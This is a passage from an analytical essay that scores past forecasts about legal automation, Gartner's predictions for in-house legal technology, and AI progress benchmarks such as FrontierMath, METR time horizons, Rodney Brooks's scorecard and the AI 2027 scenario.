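| Jobs in private practice | 20,810 | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Jobs in firms of more than 500 lawyers | about 7,130 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| Employment rate | 93.4% | 92.8% | −0.6 points |

The employment rate was still the second highest on record, and a record 84.6% of graduates were in jobs that require admission to the bar. Most of the fall in jobs matches the fall in graduates. If the class of 2025 had found work at the previous year's rate, it would have held about 32,860 jobs, only 240 more than it did. James Leipold makes a similar point in *The Job Market for New Law Grads* and attributes the results to supply and demand.

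The largest firms cut their intake for the first time since 2014. The smaller graduating class explains less of the fall at these firms, because they have plenty of applicants and could have hired as many graduates as before. They also ran smaller summer programmes in 2025, so NALP expects a further fall for the class of 2026. Gray, NALP's executive director, leaves open whether this is a correction after several exceptional years or a structural shift driven "at least in part, by generative AI".

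AI probably does not explain much of the fall in 2025. The federal government hired 37% fewer graduates after a hiring freeze, and public interest groups hired 14% fewer after losing funding. Large firms usually recruit through summer programmes a year before graduation, so they would have chosen most of their hires from this class by 2024, when legal AI tools were much weaker. Much of the gap between entry-level hiring and its old peak also opened long before ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Record-setting employment rate for class of 2024 law grads comes with asterisk* reports that the class of 2024 found nearly 1,800 fewer jobs than the class of 2007. On that basis, the class of 2025 found about 12% fewer jobs than the class of 2007.

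There is less evidence from Britain. The Law Society expected the number of legal jobs, including part-time ones, to fall from 321,000 in 2016 to about 316,000 from 2020 onwards. The Law Society Gazette reported a later set of scenarios in which employment also peaked in 2016 and was already declining. A small decline would fit the Law Society's forecast, but it would be little evidence for or against Deloitte's, which doesn't end for another ten years.

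Profits and starting salaries show no collapse. Simon and colleagues report that average profits per partner at large US firms rose from $324,500 in 1987 to about $1.66 million in 2017, more than doubling after inflation. The median starting salary at firms of more than 500 lawyers was $225,000 for the class of 2025, which firms would be unlikely to offer if they expected clients to stop paying for junior lawyers' time. Across all private practice the median fell 3.1% to $155,000, but NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026) attributes this to mergers and changes in which firms hired, rather than to general pay cuts.

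Lawyers have started using AI in large numbers. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, 30% of respondents used it in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The British law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) surveyed the legal sector and found that adoption was accelerating.

| Forecast | Subject | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind, 1996: online services become the main source of legal help | Services | 2015 | Perhaps true by number of enquiries, false by money |
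| Susskind, 2008: many traditional lawyers' jobs eroded or eliminated | Jobs | No firm date | No sign in US totals |
| New York Times, 2011: software replaces lawyers who review documents | Tasks and jobs | Already under way | Right about the task, mostly wrong about the jobs |
| Jomati, 2014: far fewer associates and cheap routine work | Jobs and prices | About 2030 | Open; large US firms hired fewer graduates in 2025 |
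| Jomati, 2014: structural revolution or collapse | Firms | About 2030 | Open; no collapse so far |
| Deloitte, 2016: 114,000 jobs at high risk of automation | Jobs | 2036 | Open |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023: AI could automate 44% of legal tasks | Tasks | No date | Plausible |

### ROSS Intelligence, the "robot lawyer"

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence after entering a competition to find uses for Watson, IBM's question-answering system. The law firm Baker & Hostetler bought a licence for the company's research tool, ROSS. *Meet Ross, the World's First Robot Lawyer* (Addady, 2016) reported in May 2016 that the firm had "hired" ROSS for its bankruptcy practice of nearly 50 lawyers. ROSS Intelligence's chief executive, Andrew Arruda, called the tool "the world's first artificially intelligent attorney", according to the New Zealand Law Society's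 *AI attorney to join US law firm*.

A lawyer could ask ROSS a question in ordinary English, and it would return relevant passages from a collection of about ten million court opinions, but it could not write anything of its own. ROSS was useful, but legal research accounted for only 0.5% of the hours the largest firms billed in Remus and Levy's data. The true share is probably higher, since clients dislike paying for research and firms often record it as something else. Still, even a perfect research tool would have replaced only a small part of a bankruptcy lawyer's work.

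To train the system, ROSS paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled as "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" answers. The contractor based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service.

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in the spring of 2020. That December, ROSS's *Announcement* (2020) told customers that the company could not raise money while the lawsuit continued and would end its service on 31 January 2021. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Pioneer ROSS to Close, Marking End of Era* (2020) said ROSS was already struggling before the lawsuit began. The trade site thought ROSS would not have survived on its own even without the lawsuit, because its technology had not been cutting edge "for a couple of years now" (quoted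 in eDiscovery Today's *ROSS Gets a Dose of Reality*, 2020). The two explanations may both be true, since a company with falling prospects and a large legal bill is hard to finance.

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because it used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in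 very few ways. The court noted that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training language models is fair use.

Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own AI search tool, so ROSS's failure is poor evidence that legal research is hard to automate. Lawyers got the technology from the company that already owned the data. A 2016 prediction that research software would spread would have been more accurate than a prediction that ROSS would be the company to sell it.

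### Was law resistant, or were the forecasts early?

This record may show that the legal profession resists automation. American lawyers have a legal monopoly on practising law, and in most states outsiders can't own shares in law firms, which limits investment in technology. In a 2017 survey that Simon and colleagues cite, 65% of law firm leaders said their partners resisted most efforts to change. The psychologist Larry Richard found that lawyers averaged 90 out of 100 on a measure of scepticism, compared with 50 for the general population.

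A 2007 law partly tested the argument about monopoly by allowing outsiders to invest in law firms in England. Susskind had expected such investors to build businesses with fewer lawyers and more advanced systems. Nine years later Deloitte described the effect of the new firms as "slow", though gaining momentum, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. Cheap human labour seems at least as important, since it competed with software in document and contract review. Rising demand also matters, because clients who pay less for each document may send more of them.

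The other reading is that the forecasts were early and are now coming true. The best evidence for it is that the technical obstacles Remus and Levy described in 2017 have largely gone. Tasks that they thought software would barely affect made up 56% of the hours at the largest firms, and many of those tasks consist of writing and conversation. Simon and colleagues had warned that Remus and Levy were underestimating progress, noting that Levy had co-written a 2004 forecast that computers would not replace human drivers, six years before Google announced its self-driving cars. People who doubted automation have underestimated what machines could do, while people who predicted the end of lawyers have been too quick to assume that this capability would eliminate jobs.

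But forecasters have also claimed before that this time is different. Simon and his colleagues wrote in 2018 that the threat to the profession was "no longer theoretical". Deloitte forecast a tipping point for 2020, and Jomati later thought one might be months away. EY's *The law firm of the future* now describes the sector as having reached a "structural inflection point". If Susskind's 1996 forecast came fully true tomorrow, its slippage would be (2026 − 1996) / (2015 − 1996) ≈ 1.6, and a student who had given up law in 1996 because of it would have missed thirty years of a well-paid career.

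The second reading is probably right about tasks, but one year of lower hiring, which also had several other causes, is not enough to show that it is right about jobs.

### Forecasts that could settle it

Two forecasts about American jobs are nearly opposite. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that by 2030 AI could take over half of the office jobs in which people start their careers, and Deloitte applies this warning to law. If law lost half of its entry-level jobs, the class of 2030 would find about 16,000 jobs, compared with 32,619 for the class of 2025. MyCase reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of lawyers' jobs to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, with about 31,500 openings a year. The forecasts cover slightly different jobs, but they differ enough for graduate hiring in 2030 to show which was closer. Amodei was speaking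 about white-collar work in general, so he could still be right if law turned out to be an exception.

The scenarios in the Law Society Gazette would help to test predictions about legal tasks separately from predictions about prices. In them, everyone has a "free" lawyer similar to Apple's assistant Siri by 2030, and lawyers' pay drops "dramatically" between 2023 and 2030. Free chatbots already answer legal questions, so the first prediction may well come true in some form. If it does, but pay at large firms is still near its present level in 2030, the forecast will have been right about the technology but not about its effect on the market. Jomati's prediction of cheap routine work is due at about the same time.

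The Law Society's forecast for 2038 will be harder to check, because nobody can observe how many jobs the sector would have had without the extra automation. Deloitte's figure of 114,000 automated jobs is also hard to check, because a machine can take over a job while the person who held it moves to another in the same firm.

Graduate hiring next year won't settle whether technology is replacing lawyers either, because NALP already expects the largest firms to have hired fewer people. The reason for a fall matters as much as its size. If large firms hired fewer graduates for several years while their revenue and the number of applicants grew, automation would be the most likely explanation. If hiring fell only when clients were cutting their budgets, as it did after 2008, the cause would be an ordinary recession.

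## Gartner's forecasts for company legal departments, scored

Most large companies have legal departments, which employ lawyers, buy software and hire outside law firms. In February 2021 Gartner made five forecasts about these departments, all due by the end of 2024 or 2025. Gartner (2021) announced three in a press release. The other two appear in a Gartner article that the blogger timstremen (2022) reposted in *Some New Technologies That Might Continue the Flattening*.

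| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technology rises from 3.9% to about 12% of in-house budgets | 2025 | Miss |
| Departments replace 20% of generalist lawyers with other staff | 2024 | Probably a miss |
| Departments automate 50% of the legal work on major corporate transactions | 2024 | Needs a repeat of Gartner's 2019 survey |
| Departments gain only 30% of the potential benefit of contract software | 2025 | Impossible to score |
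| At least 25% of spending on legal applications goes to general technology companies | 2025 | Needs spending figures by vendor |

Every forecast has a percentage and a year, but a grader can test only the first two forecasts against published surveys. Gartner seems to have been wrong about both, though two are too few for a meaningful hit rate.

### The 12% forecast and its baselines

According to Gartner, technology's share of in-house budgets had grown from 2.6% in 2017 to 3.9% in 2020. The arithmetic is:

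- growth from 2017 to 2020: (3.9 / 2.6)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 14.5% a year
- the share in 2025 at the same rate: 3.9% × 1.145⁵ ≈ 7.7%
- growth needed to reach 12%: (12 / 3.9)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 25% a year

Gartner was therefore forecasting five straight years of much faster growth than before. Its main reason was that the pandemic had given legal departments more work but no money for extra staff, so they would have to buy software.

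The earlier trend is uncertain. *A Roadmap for Technology Adoption in Legal* (Wiles, 2019) cites a 2018 Gartner benchmark of 61 companies, whose legal departments spent only about 2% of their budgets on technology. If that figure is comparable with the 3.9% for 2020, the share was growing by 40% a year and at that rate would have reached 21% in 2025. More likely, the surveys covered different companies or measured different budgets.

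### What departments spent

Scoring the forecast requires knowing what the 12% is a share of. Outside law firms' fees make up nearly half of a legal department's total spending. Gartner (2019) had listed salaries, training, IT systems and software as "in-house line items", so the 12% is most naturally read as a share of internal spending alone.

The Association of Corporate Counsel, or ACC (2025), surveyed 395 legal departments and found that the median department spent 4% of its *total* legal budget on technology. ACC counts technology as inside spending, which averaged 55% of the total. The 4% therefore converts to

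4% / 0.55 ≈ 7.3% of inside spending,

which is close to the 7.7% that the old trend would have produced.

In ACC's direct breakdown of inside spending, however, lawyers account for 78%, other staff for 18%, and everything else, including technology, for 4%. The two results are hard to reconcile, though some of the gap may exist because one is a median and the other an average. Also, 20% of departments said legal technology was not part of their budget, and another 24% shared the cost with other departments. Some of them may have reported this spending when ACC asked about technology but left it out of their inside spending.

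The 2026 edition seems to agree with the lower figure. *Total Legal Spend by Company Revenue Hits Six-Year Low in 2026* (2026), a release from Major, Lindsey & Africa, the recruitment firm that produces the survey with ACC, puts "technology/overhead" at 5% of its budget category. Global Legal Post's *Global corporate legal spend as a percentage of revenue falls to lowest* (2026) describes this as 5% of "legal spend", which would be about 9% of internal spending, but that is almost certainly a misreading. Major, Lindsey & Africa's *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives lawyers 77% of internal spending. If technology and overhead took 5% of internal spending, 18% would remain for other staff, exactly as in 2025. Technology's own share must be lower than 5%, since that figure includes overhead.

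CLOC (2025), an association for people who run legal departments, provides a separate check from a 2024 survey of 186 organisations, most of them much larger than those in ACC's data. Median spending on technology was $701,900, which is 3.2% of the median internal spending of $21.7 million.

| Measure | Technology as a share of in-house spending | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ACC 2025, converted from total spending | about 7.3% | 1.6 |
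| ACC 2025, "any other inside spend" | at most 4% | at least 3 |
| ACC 2026, technology and overhead | less than 5% | more than 2.4 |
| CLOC, ratio of medians | 3.2% | 3.7 |

The forecast was too high on all four measures. The trend baseline was closest on the first, and the "nothing changes" baseline was closest on the other three. If Gartner meant 12% of the total legal budget, the actual share was 4%, almost exactly what the "nothing changes" baseline predicted.

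Gartner's forecast looks more accurate if median technology spending is divided by median inside spending. ACC reported medians of $123,000 and $1.2 million, a ratio of about 10%, which would put Gartner closer than either baseline. For companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, the ratio is nearly 13%. But dividing one median by another can combine figures from different departments, and CLOC's 3.2% has the same weakness. ACC's own median for technology's share at those smaller companies is 5% of total spending, or about 8% of inside spending.

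Gartner also described the rise to 12% as a threefold increase in spending, which is true only if the rest of the budget stays the same. At a share of 7.3%, technology spending would have tripled in dollars if in-house budgets had grown by about 60% in five years, but that is a lot of growth for departments that Gartner expected to be short of money.

The forecast stays open until about mid-2027 under the rule that allows an error of 30% of the horizon. Even if the share was 7.3% at the end of 2025, it would have to grow by almost 40% a year to reach 12% by then.

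Part of the explanation may be that departments hired people after all. ACC's median number of lawyers per $1 billion of company revenue rose from 3.6 in 2021 to 4.2 in 2025. It dropped to 3 in the 2026 survey, so the staffing squeeze Gartner expected may have come several years late.

### Replacing generalist lawyers

Gartner expected departments to replace 20% of their generalist lawyers with non-lawyers, such as specialists in technology and operations. Nobody publishes a count of generalists, but a change this large should be visible in lawyers' share of the staff. In a department of 100 people with 66 lawyers, half of them generalists, replacing a fifth of the generalists would cut that share from 66% to about 59%.

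In ACC's surveys, lawyers made up 66% of legal staff in 2021, 65% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. The share of legal operations staff, who manage a department's budgets, processes and technology, fell from 6% to 5% between 2021 and 2025, although Gartner had expected such roles to grow.

This is good evidence against the forecast but not proof. Departments could have kept the lawyers' share steady by replacing generalists while hiring specialist lawyers, which Gartner said some large companies were already doing. But they would have had to hire almost exactly enough specialists to offset the loss of generalists, so the forecast probably failed.

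### Forecasts without a measure

The forecast about corporate transactions, such as mergers, at least has a baseline. In a 2019 Gartner survey, departments reported that they had automated 33% of this work on average and that 55% could be automated. Reaching the forecast 50% by 2024 would have required automating about nine-tenths of the work they thought could be automated. To score the forecast, Gartner would have to ask similar departments the same question again. Surveys of which tools departments own aren't enough, because a department with contract software may use it for a tenth of its work or for nearly all of it.

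Even the 33% is doubtful, because it depends on what each respondent counted as automated, and a third seems high for an industry that Gartner itself described as slow to automate.

In its contract software forecast, Gartner warned that companies would buy ambitious systems for drafting, tracking and renewing contracts without planning properly, and so capture only 30% of the potential benefit. That percentage can't be measured because nobody knows what the full benefit would be. Gartner (2025) later surveyed 140 legal functions and found that most had failed to capture the full benefits of their technology. This fits the warning, but it would also be true if most of them had captured 90%. *Legal teams struggle to fully leverage technology* (Robbie, 2025) reports that only 34% in the same survey thought their technology had stayed within its agreed budget, but this concerns cost rather than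 benefit.

A contract-software vendor turned Gartner's warning into a sales pitch. In Above the Law's *Overworked Attorneys Can Look Forward to These Three Legal Technology Shifts*, a ContractPodAi executive told readers that departments that planned well could expect "at least 30 percent" of the potential benefit, whereas Gartner had written "only 30%".

The last of the five forecasts was that general technology companies would receive at least a quarter of spending on legal applications. CLOC lists the most popular product in each of 16 categories of legal technology, and Microsoft leads in two. But the list doesn't measure spending, and a grader would also have to decide how much of the cost of a company-wide Microsoft licence counts as spending on legal applications.

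Gartner made five more forecasts for 2025 a year later. *Gartner Top Legal and Compliance Tech Predictions for 2022 and Beyond* (Hutto and Audet, 2022) predicted that all "leading" contract systems would be able to scan and interpret contracts. This is nearly true by definition, because analysts would hardly call a system leading if it lacked a feature its rivals had.

When Gartner (2022) announced another of these forecasts, its analyst Zack Hutto said that effective, broad-based "off the shelf" automation for legal work was unlikely within three years. This forecast of the technology's capability looks too pessimistic. ChatGPT appeared nine months later, and by 2025 about half of the departments in ACC's survey were using AI. Their use of AI doesn't prove that the products were effective, so Hutto may have been right until his deadline in February 2025, but probably not for much longer.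 Gartner seems to have overestimated legal departments' spending and underestimated the technology.

### Doubling by 2027, and doubling by 2028

Gartner (2024) predicted in November 2024 that leaders of legal, risk, compliance and audit departments would double their technology spending by 2027. That is a smaller total increase than in the earlier forecast that failed, but doubling in three years requires growth of 26% a year, about the same rate. In the same announcement, Gartner placed AI for these departments at the peak of inflated expectations and advised "healthy skepticism".

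In May 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that legal technology budgets would double by 2028. Doubling from 2026 would require growth of 41% a year. Gartner gave no global figure for spending now or in 2028, according to Global Legal Post's *In-house legaltech budgets to double worldwide by 2028 amid AI boom*. Without a starting figure, Gartner's clients can't tell what amount would count as double.

A doubling is more plausible than it was in 2021 because departments can now buy much more capable software. But the money would mostly have to come from other parts of the budget. Harbor (2025), the consultancy that runs CLOC's survey, found that 47% of departments expected their inside spending to rise, down from 65% a year earlier. If in-house budgets don't grow, doubling technology spending would raise its share to about 6–15%, depending on which estimate of the current share is right. The share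 would pass 12% only if the highest estimate, 7.3%, is right. In that case, the 2021 forecast might come true in 2028, with a slippage of (2028 − 2021) / (2025 − 2021) = 1.75.

The best test would be to ask the same departments for their technology spending in dollars in 2026 and 2028. Comparing the medians of two yearly surveys is less reliable, because different companies take part each year. Median total legal spending fell from $3.8 million in ACC's 2024 report to $2.6 million in its 2025 report, partly because more small companies answered.

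Comparing companies of similar size would partly solve this problem. In ACC's 2025 report, median technology spending was $70,000 at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue and $1.8 million at those with $20 billion or more. If spending was still at those levels in 2026, a doubling would mean about $140,000 and $3.6 million in 2028. The survey would also have to include technology that other departments pay for. Otherwise, moving a software contract from the IT budget to the legal budget would look like growth.

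Gartner's forecast for the whole legal technology market is easier to score because it has a starting figure. Bloomberg Law's *AI to Help Double Legal Tech Market Over Five Years, Gartner Says* (2024) reports that Gartner expected the market to grow from about $23 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2027, or 17% a year. But that total includes purchases by law firms, so the market could reach $50 billion even if company legal departments don't double their budgets.

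### Bots that answer legal requests

Gartner has also twice forecast how much routine work software would take over inside companies. Gartner (2020) predicted in January 2020 that "lawbots" would handle a quarter of internal legal requests by 2023. These requests are questions employees send to the legal department, such as whether a contract needs a lawyer's review.

The forecast almost certainly failed. In October 2022, Gartner (2022) reported that most departments still had no systematic way to receive and sort such requests. CLOC's survey found that 37% had software for this in 2024, a year after the forecast's deadline. If departments received similar numbers of requests and bots worked only where such software existed, the bots would have had to handle 25 / 37 ≈ 68% of the requests in those departments to reach 25% overall.

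Gartner also predicted that a third of legal departments would have a dedicated legal technology expert by 2023. Whether that came true depends on who counts as a dedicated expert. Gartner (2020) surveyed 126 legal leaders that summer and found that 58% of departments had a legal operations manager, and that 76% of those managers maintained technology as part of their job. If those managers count, about 44% of departments already had an expert in 2020. If the expert must work only on technology, the forecast could easily have been wrong.

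In May 2026, Gartner again made a forecast about requests, predicting that by 2029, 60% of legal departments will have AI systems that receive every request and answer half of them without a human. If departments receive similar numbers of requests, these systems would answer 30% of all requests (0.60 × 0.50), only slightly more than the quarter Gartner had expected by 2023. Gartner also predicts that by 2029, self-service systems will take on half of all contract reviews and pass one in ten of those to a person, which would leave 45% of all reviews with no human involved.

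These forecasts should be easier to check than the lawbot forecast, because a system that receives every request can also record who answered it. A grader would need those records from a representative group of departments, including ones that didn't buy such a system. If bots first handle a quarter of requests in 2029, the original forecast will have a slippage of (2029 − 2020) / (2023 − 2020) = 3.

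## Forecasts of AI progress and AI adoption since 2022

Like Gartner, forecasters with much better credentials underestimated AI in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasting. They gave probabilities, so their forecasts can be scored in ways that Gartner's can't.

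### The 2022 tournament

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
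| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and one of 8.6% scores about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since a good forecaster's 2% events should happen 2% of the time. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't four independent tests because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

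The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times.

The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both kinds of technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The contrast between the subjects also fits the difference between capability and adoption. One AI system with a gold-level score was enough to settle the Olympiad question, whereas somebody had to finance and build carbon-capture plants before the plants could remove any carbon.

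Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. That makes "nothing changes" hard to beat overall, but it would have been a very inaccurate forecast for the AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "nothing changes" and none that it beat "the trend continues".

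### Forecasts made a year ahead

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter horizon. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast that year's progress, and 421 replied. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares their median answers with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
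|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
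| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was more accurate than assuming nothing would change on every measure except public concern. It did especially well on FrontierMath, where it was off by less than a point. Some respondents answered before the survey's organisers had updated the starting scores, so a few forecasts were better than they appear in the table.

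The revenue forecast was only 53% of the outcome. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was already about $6.4 billion. But many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they expected unusually fast progress, with half of them thinking that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030.

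The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, which gives

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mostly because respondents doubted that models could give beginners much help with biological weapons.

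### FrontierMath and time horizons in 2026

In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems harder than those in the survey. The best score at the time was about 5 or 6%. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put a 50% chance on the best score being 10–20% by the end of the year, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The record on 21 December was 18.8%, within the range the traders had favored, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025).

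Forecasters did much worse on 2026. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders considered 60–70% the most likely range for the end of the year and gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which could give the company's models an unfair advantage, though the evidence from an earlier model is reassuring. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 38% on Tier 4. It solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. A model also can't score 97.6% without solving nearly all of the withheld problems, unless the revision removed most of them.

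Forecasts of "time horizons" have been closer. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long those tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluator METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and has the AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to finish tasks that take people that long.

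The best public models had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best models' horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had come third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours on 20 November, it will be 27 × 2^(1.35/3.6) ≈ 35 hours on 31 December, which is below her 80th percentile. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given a little under 20 hours, also a decent forecast, although METR's recent measurements show faster growth.

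Within weeks, however, Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. So far her original forecast looks better than the revised one. As she pointed out, the estimate that changed her mind was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

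The comparison isn't quite fair to her second forecast. METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR added harder ones. Models might have shown a longer horizon if it had added more tasks like the old ones instead. She had expected the old tasks to reach their limit and was guessing what METR would find if it could measure such horizons.

The November figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who predicted 27-hour horizons would have been right about software but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about research that depends on judgement.

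### Rodney Brooks's long list

Among people who expect slow progress, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has probably graded his own predictions the most persistently. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that the predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

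In 2018, when many companies were promising driverless taxis and household robots within a few years, Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Waymo, the leading US operator, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. Electric cars had less than 8.5% of the market in 2025. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), Brooks marked these and five other predictions as settled before their dates, which is reasonable with so little time left.

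However, most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", so they are wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060, or never. These predictions would have been useful to a client who wanted to avoid buying too early, but they didn't indicate when to buy.

Brooks also predicted that some things would happen by a given date. These predictions are riskier, and their record is mixed. He expected more than one suborbital space tourist flight a week by 2026, and that hasn't happened. He expected a major city to ban ordinary cars from a sizeable area by 2031 to make way for driverless ones, and now thinks that prediction is in "grave danger". But he was right that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published the ideas behind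 it. He counts large language models as that next big thing and admits he had no idea it would be them. A stricter grader might object that language models are a form of deep learning.

Brooks's treatment of Waymo is harder to accept. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's passengers would probably say they already use one. Brooks replies that remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do, so Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised in 2018. That description is fair, but he relaxed the requirement that cars operate without remote help for his prediction about 50 cities, where Waymo falls short anyway. If he relaxed it for both predictions, the 2032 one would already be wrong.

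### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was far more aggressive. It describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that real progress has been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It also finds that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

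AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 personal-assistant agents would struggle to attract users while specialised coding agents changed how programmers worked, and this is roughly what happened. It predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%.

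The overall figure depends on how the group combines the results. Averaging the categories gives 58–66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it thinks is a weaker indicator of AI progress. This choice counts against the group's own scenario, which is unusual when forecasters grade themselves.

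By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated the pace at 70–90%. Some of this improvement may come from dropping old predictions from the list, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fared badly. The update also acknowledged that the scenario's mid-2026 events in China, where the government consolidates the country's AI projects, had not happened. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion surveys.

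Slippage is 1 divided by the pace, so a pace of 65% means a slippage of about 1.5, and a pace of 70–90% means one between 1.1 and 1.4. Under the rule that allows an error of 30% of the horizon, slippage can be up to 1.3, so whether the scenario passes depends on where in the August range the true figure lies. Either way, the scenario has been closer than most forecasts of new technology, though its most dramatic events aren't due until 2027.

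In November, the AI Futures Project calculated that progress at the scenario's pace would give an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's best *50%* horizon, also from November, is 27 hours, and the 80% horizon must be shorter. On this measure the scenario was too fast by a factor of more than four, unless METR's new tasks are much harder than the old ones.

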